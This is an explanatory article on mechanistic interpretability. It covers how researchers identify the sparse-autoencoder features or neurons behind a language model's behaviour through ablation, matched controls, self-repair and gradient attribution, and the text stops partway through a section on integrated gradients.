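# How to locate the internal features responsible for a language model's behaviour

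## What it means for a feature to be responsible for a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers passed between the layers are the model's internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks compute their outputs, split this activity into units called "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. They often want to know which few features are responsible for a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request or choosing a plural verb. This is a narrower goal than explaining all of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that complete explanation, but *Interpretability team priorities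 update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned more towards research it expects to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

A feature can be "responsible" for a behaviour in several senses, and an experiment that supports a claim of responsibility in one sense may not test it in another. Distinguishing these senses requires some background on what the units are and how to quantify a behaviour.

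### Activations, gradients and features

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. An attention block adds information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block adds the result of a calculation on the token's own vector. The vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

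r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the model, such as the residual stream at layer 9 on the last token. That list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard choice for experiments because it runs on an ordinary computer.

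The gradient of an output with respect to an activation vector is a list of slopes, one for each entry. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that entry moved by a tiny amount. One backward pass computes all the slopes, using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once. But a slope may change as the entry moves away from its current value, so it may not accurately predict the effect of setting the entry to zero.

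Single entries of the residual stream mostly have no clear meaning of their own. The usual hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across all the entries, and that a model packs in more such directions than it has entries by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover these directions. It works in two steps, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write in the standard form:

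z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line encodes an activation vector x as a much longer list z, where σ is a function such as ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line decodes z into x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on activity in z, so that only a few entries of z are nonzero on any one token.

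Each entry of z is a feature, and its value is the feature's activity. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, multiplied by its activity. The set of all learned directions is the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

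The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and the difference x − x̂ is called the reconstruction error. In Templeton et al.'s dictionaries, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. He et al. measure the error both by the share of variance explained and by how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. In their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, allowing more features to be active barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the predictions. If part of a behaviour depends on what the SAE fails to reconstruct, no feature in the dictionary will account for that part.

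Neurons, the hidden units inside MLP blocks, avoid the problem because they belong to the model itself and need no extra training. Researchers turned away from them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the rise of SAEs. Recent work has reconsidered neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token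 "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The number of neurons that matter on a given token is less settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the expert blocks of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allows the same increase in loss across 23 open models and finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A researcher can reasonably start from either kind of unit, and "feature" covers both.

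### Turning a behaviour into a number

The claim "the model recognises sadness" is too vague to test, so the researcher must pick a number to stand for the behaviour, called a behaviour measure. Every later result is relative to that measure.

The most common choice is a logit difference. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt in which John asks to be left alone, ending with the words "John feels", and took the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Because softmax divides every token's score by the same total, a logit difference is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

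logit(sad) − logit(happy) = log [p(sad) / p(happy)]

A value of zero means that the two words are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A log-probability can be computed for one word without choosing another to compare it with. In the same example it would be log p(sad), which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. An intervention that raised only the logits of "sad" and "happy", by the same amount, would not change the logit difference, but it would raise log p(sad) and lower the probability of the remaining words. The prediction loss that Tigges and colleagues used is the negative log-probability of the tokens that actually come next, averaged over a long text.

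Some behaviours appear only in a whole answer, so a person or a program has to grade the completion. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied when a model declines to answer because it does not know the person or film in question. They had a second language model sort each answer into one of six categories, four of which counted as declining. On 574 answers that two people had also labelled, the grader reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.94. He and colleagues used a cruder test for refusals, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is easy to run but also counts an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal. Category labels provide no gradient, so gradient methods usually need a logit difference or a log-probability instead.

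The choice of measure can change which features look responsible. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the answers "Sacramento" and "Albany". The top features concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. With other comparison words, they sometimes got features for trivia questions or general geography, which they suspected made the model more likely to name a city. Such features would help explain why the model named a city at all, but they are of little use for explaining why it named Sacramento rather than Albany.

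### Five claims

With units and a measure in hand, "this feature is responsible for that behaviour" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Activity | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs. |
| Prediction | The feature's activity distinguishes prompts that show the behaviour from prompts that do not. |
| Necessity | Removing the feature weakens the behaviour. |
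| Sufficiency | Keeping the feature while removing the rest preserves the behaviour. |
| Control | Adding the feature produces the behaviour. |

Activity is the weakest evidence that a feature is responsible for a behaviour. In the prompt about John, several of the most active features responded to the marker that opens every text. These features are active whatever the model writes, so their activity doesn't help predict whether it will write "sad". Even with such features excluded, strong activity is a poor guide to how much a feature affects the output. On the Sacramento prompt, only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

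A feature can predict a behaviour very well without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE on a late layer yielded features specific to single names, each far more active when its name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. The intact model preferred the right name by 3.73 logits on average, which is odds of about 42 to 1. Ablating the name features cut this preference by 0.7 logits, which would halve the odds but still leave the right name far ahead. With fifteen of the features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The features therefore contribute to the logit difference, but the correct answer hardly depends on them. A researcher who had recorded only right and wrong answers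 would have missed that contribution.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A component can meet one condition without the other. Suppose that two features each have activity 1 and that the behaviour measure equals the larger of the two activities. Removing either feature changes nothing because the other sustains the behaviour in full, so each is sufficient but not necessary. This arrangement is called redundancy. If the measure instead equals the smaller activity, removing either feature destroys the behaviour, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Real networks contain mixtures of both arrangements, so a small effect from removing one feature is weak evidence that the feature plays no part.

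Both claims extend to sets of features, and in practice they come in degrees. Arora and colleagues use two ratios. Write m(all) for the behaviour measure in the intact model, m(none) for its value when every unit under study is replaced by its average, and m(S) for its value when only the set S is left alone:

faithfulness = [m(S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Faithfulness measures sufficiency, and a value of 1 means that S alone restores the whole behaviour. Completeness is the same ratio computed with everything outside S in place of S. Its ideal value is 0, because removing a set that contains everything necessary should leave none of the behaviour. Both results hold only for the prompts tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a feature necessary on one distribution of text may have a substitute on another.

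Steering, which means artificially raising a feature's activity, can show that the feature controls a behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activity, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering can change a behaviour even when removing the feature does not. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to it, because the model carries the same information in several features and at several tokens. But control does not establish that the model ordinarily relies on the feature, since steering can push activity far beyond the values that natural text produces.

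### Why cheap methods tempt

Ablation directly tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher sets the feature's activity to zero or some other reference value, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in the behaviour measure. This change is the feature's effect.

Attribution uses the gradient to estimate the effect of removing a feature without removing it. A single backward pass gives estimates for every feature, on the assumption that the gradient stays constant as each feature's activation falls from its current value to zero.

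Other methods look for features that seem to belong together, without using the behaviour measure. A decoder-weight neighbourhood is the set of features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of a chosen feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks.

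Co-activation is the tendency of two features to be active on the same tokens or prompts. It can be measured by recording the features' activity over a body of text, without intervening on the model.

Features can be treated as the nodes of a graph, with links between those that are similar or active together. A community is a group of features more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the graph, and researchers hope its members together perform one function.

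These shortcuts are appealing mostly because they need far less computation. A full set of ablations requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token. At 300 active features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 300,000 runs. Even those runs would not reveal redundancy, which shows up only when features are ablated in groups, and a dictionary of 34 million features contains more than 500 trillion pairs. By comparison, finding the nearest neighbours of one decoder direction takes one pass over a table of weights, without running the model. But similarity of weights is not one of the five claims, and co-activation is relevant at most to activity and prediction. Only an intervention can show whether features found in these ways have any effect on the behaviour.

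## Measuring a feature's effect by removing it

The measured effect of an ablation depends on which prompts the researcher chooses, where in the model the edit happens, and what value replaces the feature's activity.

### The procedure

The researcher first collects prompts that produce the behaviour and closely matched prompts that do not. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. They made each false statement by swapping one attribute in a true statement for another of the same type, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. The two prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, so a difference in the model's activity between them is unlikely to come from the topic or the phrasing.

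The next step is to choose a layer and one or more tokens. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Munigety chose these using activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on its counterpart. Copying the output of a single attention head in layer 9 at the last token fully restored the preference for the right name, so Munigety trained the SAE on that layer and token.

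For many features no token stands out in this way, and the measured effect then depends heavily on which token is chosen. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed single SAE features from two small Gemma models, each at up to six tokens where the feature was active, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the effect, more than the choice of feature and SAE combined. Researchers usually measure at the token where the feature is most active, but that token depends on the SAE. Among six SAEs that began training from identical weights, any two had the same most active token for only 13.9% of features in one of the models. Comparisons between SAEs should therefore use the same tokens, and a single effect means little unless the researcher reports the token at which it was measured.

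The edit itself takes three lines. Let x be the activation vector at the chosen place, z the list of feature activities, and v the replacement value for feature j:

z = encode(x)

z′ = z, with entry j set to v

x′ = decode(z′) + [x − decode(z)]

The bracket in the last line is the SAE's reconstruction error. Because the decoder only adds up decoder directions, everything cancels except the contribution of feature j, whose decoder direction is d_j:

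x′ = x + (v − z_j) d_j

Setting v = 0 subtracts z_j d_j from the activation vector. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on x′ and records the effect, m(x′) − m(x), where m is the behaviour measure. A negative effect means the feature was supporting the behaviour.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25. One SAE feature in layer 3 is active on most words that begin with S but inactive on "short", so ablating it on that word changes nothing. Ablating a different feature, active on variants of the word "short", had a far larger effect than ablating any other. This feature's decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and when they removed that component first, ablating the feature no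 longer had a significant effect. A researcher who tested only the feature that seems to stand for "starts with S", on this one word, would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use that information.

Mistakes in the code can also produce plausible numbers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that was meant to switch off one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. The program instead zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed all the heads. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.057 with the corrected ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A simple check for such errors in SAE ablation is to set v to the feature's current activity, which should leave the model's output unchanged.

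### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

Suppose a researcher leaves out the error and compares the intact model with a run on decode(z′). The second run lacks both the feature and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If removing the feature lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and losing the error lowers it by 1.0, the feature will seem to lower it by about 1.3 when removed. The error can matter to the behaviour because it is more than random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that it is partly predictable from the model's activations.

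Reconstruction error is especially large on the token that marks the start of a text. In one Gemma SAE, Noël found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the activation vector and its reconstruction at that position, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including that position lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, so Noël advises dropping such tokens before computing any pooled statistic.

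Another solution is to leave the error out of both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does this in one analysis and adds the error back in another. Both versions change the activation vector by exactly −z_j d_j, but from different starting points, so the effect can differ because later layers are not linear. Adding the error back keeps the starting point identical to the real model's, so it is better for claims about the model's own behaviour. However, any part of the behaviour that depends on the error will remain after every ablation and may be mistaken for the work of backup features.

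### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers mostly use one of three replacement values.

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means that the feature is absent. | The unit may never be at zero in normal use. |
| Mean activity over some reference text | The average carries no information about this prompt. | The average depends on the text, and may itself be a rare value. |
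| Activity on a counterpart prompt (resampling) | The counterpart differs only in the behaviour. | Anything the two prompts share stays in place. |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. It also lists a fourth option, the constant that minimizes the model's loss. How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of individual units on grammar tests. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, where the units' average activity is close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

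Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. Let a be a unit's activity on a prompt, a′ its activity on the counterpart, and c the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then corresponds to a "dose":

λ(v) = 2(v − c) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the counterpart's value. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false counterpart, so that a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 8. Setting the activity to zero on the true statement then gives a dose of −4, well beyond the −1 of a swap. On the false statement, the same edit gives a dose of +4, which makes the signal four times as strong when the edit was meant to delete it.

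This problem affects SAE features less, because most of them are zero on most tokens. If a feature's activity is 10 on the prompt and 0 on the counterpart, zero ablation gives a dose of −1 and is the same edit as resampling. Mean ablation suits such features less well, because an average over prompts that all show the behaviour would leave most of the feature's activity in place. So zero is a reasonable default for SAE features, but for neurons it needs to be compared with at least one other replacement.

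Setting one feature to a value it naturally takes can still leave the model in an unnatural state, because features normally occur in combinations. Removing a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge while leaving those for its towers and cables may create an activation vector that no text would produce. Some of the measured effect could then be the model's response to that unusual vector. Huang raises the same concern about setting attention heads to zero.

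### The number of runs

Testing F features one at a time on N prompts, at one token each, takes one intact run per prompt and one further run for every feature:

N + NF = N(F + 1)

Removing F features one at a time on N prompts takes N(F + 1) runs, including one unmodified run per prompt. For 100 prompts and 300 features, that is 30,100 runs. Testing each of T tokens separately raises the total to N(FT + 1). Researchers can skip zero ablation wherever a feature is inactive, and they need to rerun only the layers after the edit. Large dictionaries still require too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients and ablate only the features with the largest estimates.

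Removing a whole set of features at once takes no more compute than removing one, because each prompt still needs only one ablated run. This makes joint ablation an efficient way to test a list of candidates, provided the researcher also knows what removing any similar set would do.

### Joint ablation with matched controls

Any large enough edit will damage a model's performance. As a matched control, researchers ablate a random set of the same number of features, with similar activity, to estimate how much of the damage would occur whichever features were removed.

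Hoang and colleagues used matched controls to test features of Gemma 2 2B on four tasks in which the prompt sets out what to do. In the copying task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and produce the word that followed it. In the labelling task, the model has to give a particular label when the prompt contains certain trigger words. The third task requires applying rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the fourth requires translating single words. Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples of each task, all of which the intact model answered correctly.

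Hoang and colleagues took features from three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. The SAEs differ in how training limits the number of active features. A feature qualified for a task if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of all examples and, in at least 90% of the prompt templates, on at least 90% of the queries. Between 4 and 78 features qualified in each case. The researchers then set all the qualifying features to zero at the last token, added back the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy. For comparison, they removed 20 control sets of features, matched for size, frequency of activity and average strength.

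The table gives the percentage accuracy after the targeted ablation, then the average after the control ablations, with the number of features removed in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100% in every case.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
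| Invented rules | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 to 82.1 points, and each time by more than the average for the controls. The controls matter most when the drop is small. Removing five features of the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy on the copying task by 4.3 points, but removing five similar features lowered it by 1.7 points on average, so only about 2.6 points of the drop are specific to the chosen set. The number of features removed poorly predicts the drop in accuracy. On the invented rules, removing 78 features of the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy much less than removing 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE.

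Matching for activity matters because a feature's activity determines the size of the edit. Noël found that removing one of the most frequently active tenth of a dictionary's features typically changed the activation vector about four times as much as removing one of the least frequently active tenth. In one comparison between a trained dictionary and a partly random one, dividing each effect by the size of the edit reversed the conclusion.

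Removing a set of features can affect a behaviour more than removing random controls does, even if the features aren't specific to that behaviour. Huang used half of the prompts to pick the five attention heads with the largest effect on a copying task, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But Huang found only weak evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The heads clearly affect copying, but part of the effect of removing them may be general disruption. The tests by Hoang and colleagues show that the selected features matter for each task, but not that they serve only that task or that every feature in a set is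 necessary.

Accuracy can fail to show the effect of removing a feature when it is at or near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts correctly, so it could lose confidence without giving a new wrong answer. It scored 0% on arithmetic, so its accuracy could not fall. Log-probability changed in both cases.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Researchers usually describe a feature by the text on which it is active. Hoang and colleagues propose to describe it also by what its removal does to the output. They ablate the same feature in up to 64 contexts and each time record the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary. For feature j in context c, where "logits" stands for running the rest of the model, the change is

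Δ_j(c) = logits[decode(z without feature j)] − logits[decode(z)]

Each context thus gives one long vector. The simplest summary of these vectors is their average pairwise cosine similarity. A value near 1 means that removing the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction in every context. A low value can mean that the effects point in opposite directions along one line, fall into a few groups, spread over a small number of dimensions, or scatter without a pattern. Further tests distinguish these cases.

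Hoang and colleagues applied the method to the 239 features that had qualified for the four tasks, counting a feature once for each task where it qualified. Only 3 had a single consistent direction. Another 3 had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of these categories. It makes sense that a feature that helps with copying would not have a single direction, because removing it should lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even though it does the same job in both.

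For comparison, they examined features linked to a fixed fact, the country a city is in. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of the features with enough data had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Even in this comparison, only 25 of 10,632 features had a single consistent direction. These results all come from one layer of one small model, and most of the features received no clear label, so the exact proportions may not hold for other models.

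If a researcher tracks the logit of "apple" minus that of "car" on all copying prompts, a copying feature may have a positive effect on some prompts and a negative effect on others, so the average effect could be close to zero. A measure based on the correct answer to each prompt avoids this cancellation.

### Why removing one feature may change little

The name task in GPT-2 small shows how hard a small effect can be to interpret. Removing one of Munigety's name features caused a drop of about 0.67 logits on prompts with that feature's own name and hardly any change on other prompts. Removing the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33 but left almost all the answers right.

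Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task, but the joint ablation supports this less than it appears to. The prompts use sixteen names, and the ten most selective features each belong to a different one, so at most one or two of the removed features would have contributed on a typical prompt. If all names are equally common and the single-feature drop is 0.67 logits, removing the ten should lower the average by about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42 logits even without redundancy. The measured drop was 0.39. A later test in the same study puts the single-feature drop at 0.89, in which case there could be some compensation. The answers stay right mainly because a loss of 0.67 is small compared with a lead of 3.7. A stricter test would remove every feature that carries "Mary" on the prompts where Mary is the answer.

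The size of the effect also depends on the wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the name features were almost as active as before, but the average drop from removing one shrank from 0.89 to 0.42. Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

Attention heads provide more direct evidence of redundancy on the same task. Three heads in GPT-2 small do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight other heads, identified as backups in earlier research, roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues instead held these eight heads to their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three main heads and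 the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

This response is called self-repair. After an ablation, later parts of the model change their output, which offsets some of the damage. The same could happen after an SAE feature is removed. Munigety edited only the last token, and the patching experiments showed that information about the right name also remains at the name's own position, where later attention heads can read it.

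Researchers disagree about how self-repair works. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units are active all along and normally work against the signal, so that removing the signal merely releases their opposition. They tested this on true and false statements, where one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of each model's preference for the right verdict. They changed the activity of these neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of units in later layers at each dose λ:

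E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and a negative γ means the unit opposes them. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal.

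Three heads did not follow it, and the two mechanisms may well coexist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, that retrieve earlier text. With each removal, the backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until almost none of the suppression was left.

An ablation measures a feature's net effect. Suppose a feature adds 2 logits to the right answer and a later neuron cancels half of that. Removing the feature also removes the cancellation, so the measured drop is only 1 logit. This correctly measures the effect of removing the feature, but understates what the feature contributes in the intact model.

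### Choosing which features to remove together

Joint ablations can reveal what single ablations miss. If D(a) is the drop in the behaviour measure from removing feature a, and D(a, b) the drop from removing both a and b, their interaction is

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

Suppose two features each have activity 1. If the behaviour measure equals the larger activity, the interaction is +1, and ablating either feature alone understates its contribution. If the measure equals the smaller activity, the interaction is −1, and adding the two single-ablation effects counts the same loss twice.

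Negative interactions also occur with SAE features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports them in a model of cell biology, not a language model. In each of 20 pairs of features from shared biological pathways, removing both had less effect than the sum of removing each alone, and the overlap was greater when three features were removed together. "Redundancy" in the title therefore refers to overlapping effects, not to a hidden backup.

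Removing every combination of features becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Six features have only 64 subsets, few enough to test them all, but fifteen have 32,768. With 300 features there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and the total number of subsets has 91 digits. Testing the pairs alone on 100 prompts would take almost 4.5 million runs.

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by fixing one set in advance. They remove a set S that already seems important, then measure how much the effect of every other unit u grows:

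score(u) = [size of u's effect with S removed] − [size of u's effect in the intact model]

Removing an irrelevant unit has no effect whether or not S is present, whereas removing a backup has an effect only once S is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single units in the intact model cannot always distinguish the two. In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the score depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

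For F candidates and N prompts, the method takes N(2F + 2) runs, which is 60,200 for 300 features and 100 prompts. The researcher has to supply S, and the method finds only the units that matter once S is removed. It would still miss a further backup that becomes important only after the first backups have also failed.

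## Estimating every feature's effect at once with gradients

Ablating 300 features one at a time on 100 prompts takes about 30,000 runs of the model, whereas attribution needs one forward pass and one backward pass per prompt. For single SAE features, the estimates are usually close to the measured effects. They become unreliable when the edit is large or when the model's response to it is far from linear.

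### From ablation to attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, derive attribution from mean ablation. Their behaviour measure is the loss L of a completion, which is the negative of its log-probability, in units called nats. Let a be the activation vector at one token, ā its average over a large set of prompts, and d a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product a·d measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Ablation replaces a·d with ā·d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged:

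a′ = a − [(a − ā)·d] d

The exact effect is L(a′) − L(a). A first-order Taylor expansion estimates it by treating the loss as a straight line around a. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, then

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + g·(a′ − a)

Substituting the edit into this line gives the attribution δ, the estimated change in the loss:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The gradient g is the same for every feature, so one backward pass is enough. After that, each feature needs only two dot products, one for the slope along its direction and one for the activation's distance from average. This takes little compute even for the dictionaries of about 2 million features that the OpenAI team typically uses.

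A positive δ means ablating the feature would raise the loss, so the feature supported the completion. If g·d = −0.5 and the activation is 3 above average along d, then δ = −(−0.5)(3) = 1.5 nats, and ablating the feature should make the completion about 4.5 times less likely.

Suppose another feature has a steeper slope, g·d = −2, but the activation along its direction is exactly average. Its attribution is −(−2)(0) = 0, so the feature did not produce the completion. It could still steer the output, because pushing the activation one unit along this direction would make the completion about 7.4 times more likely, by the same straight-line estimate.

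Ranking features by the gradient g·d alone would put the feature with the steeper slope first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding features that could push a model towards a given completion, and attribution for finding those that did. They therefore advise computing attribution on completions that the model itself sampled, not on text from another source.

Their formula uses the whole activation vector and ignores the SAE's encoder, which can credit an inactive feature. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and one feature has activity 4 while the other has activity 0, the active feature alone gives the inactive one a projection of 2. To estimate the SAE ablation described earlier, which adds (v − z_j) d_j to the activation vector, the researcher can use the feature's own activity z_j:

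estimated effect = (v − z_j)(g_m·d_j)

Here g_m is the gradient of the behaviour measure. If the replacement value v is zero, an inactive feature always gets an attribution of zero.

Neel Nanda proposed this method for language models in 2023 under the name "attribution patching", using the activity on a counterpart prompt as the replacement value. Samuel Marks and colleagues then applied it to SAE features to find what they called sparse feature circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used their procedure to study how models process sentences. Some researchers take the gradient on the counterpart prompt instead of the original one, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The score then estimates the effect of restoring a component, which can differ from the effect of removing it if the gradient changes between the two prompts.

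### How close the estimates come

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution with measured effects for about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the right person. The correlation was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested four models of up to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for linear probes, which predict the output from the activity alone.

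Attribution is probably this accurate because removing one of many active features moves the activation vector only a little. Guo and colleagues also tested edits of different sizes by steering along features' decoder directions. For very small steps, attribution matched the real response almost exactly. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activity, attribution still nearly always got the sign right. At five times that activity, the real response usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Attribution is therefore a poor way to predict the effects of steering as strong as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which used ten times the feature's highest activity.

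Removing many features together is also a large edit. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used gradients to predict how ablating features in one layer would change the features in the next. It predicted the effect of ablating several features together by adding up the predictions for each one, and the error rose from 0.287 for two features to 0.458 for sixteen. A sum of attributions leaves out interactions between features, so it cannot replace joint ablation as a test for redundancy.

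### When the slope changes along the way

A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong if the slope changes between the feature's current activity and the replacement value. Suppose the behaviour measure is a sigmoid function of the feature's activity, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1, and the activity is 6. The slope there is only about 0.0025, so attribution predicts that setting the activity to zero will lower the measure by 0.015. The real drop is 0.50, from nearly 1 to 0.5. This problem, called saturation, can hide the features that support a behaviour most strongly.

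Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the replacement value v and the current activity z:

IG = (z − v) × average slope between v and z

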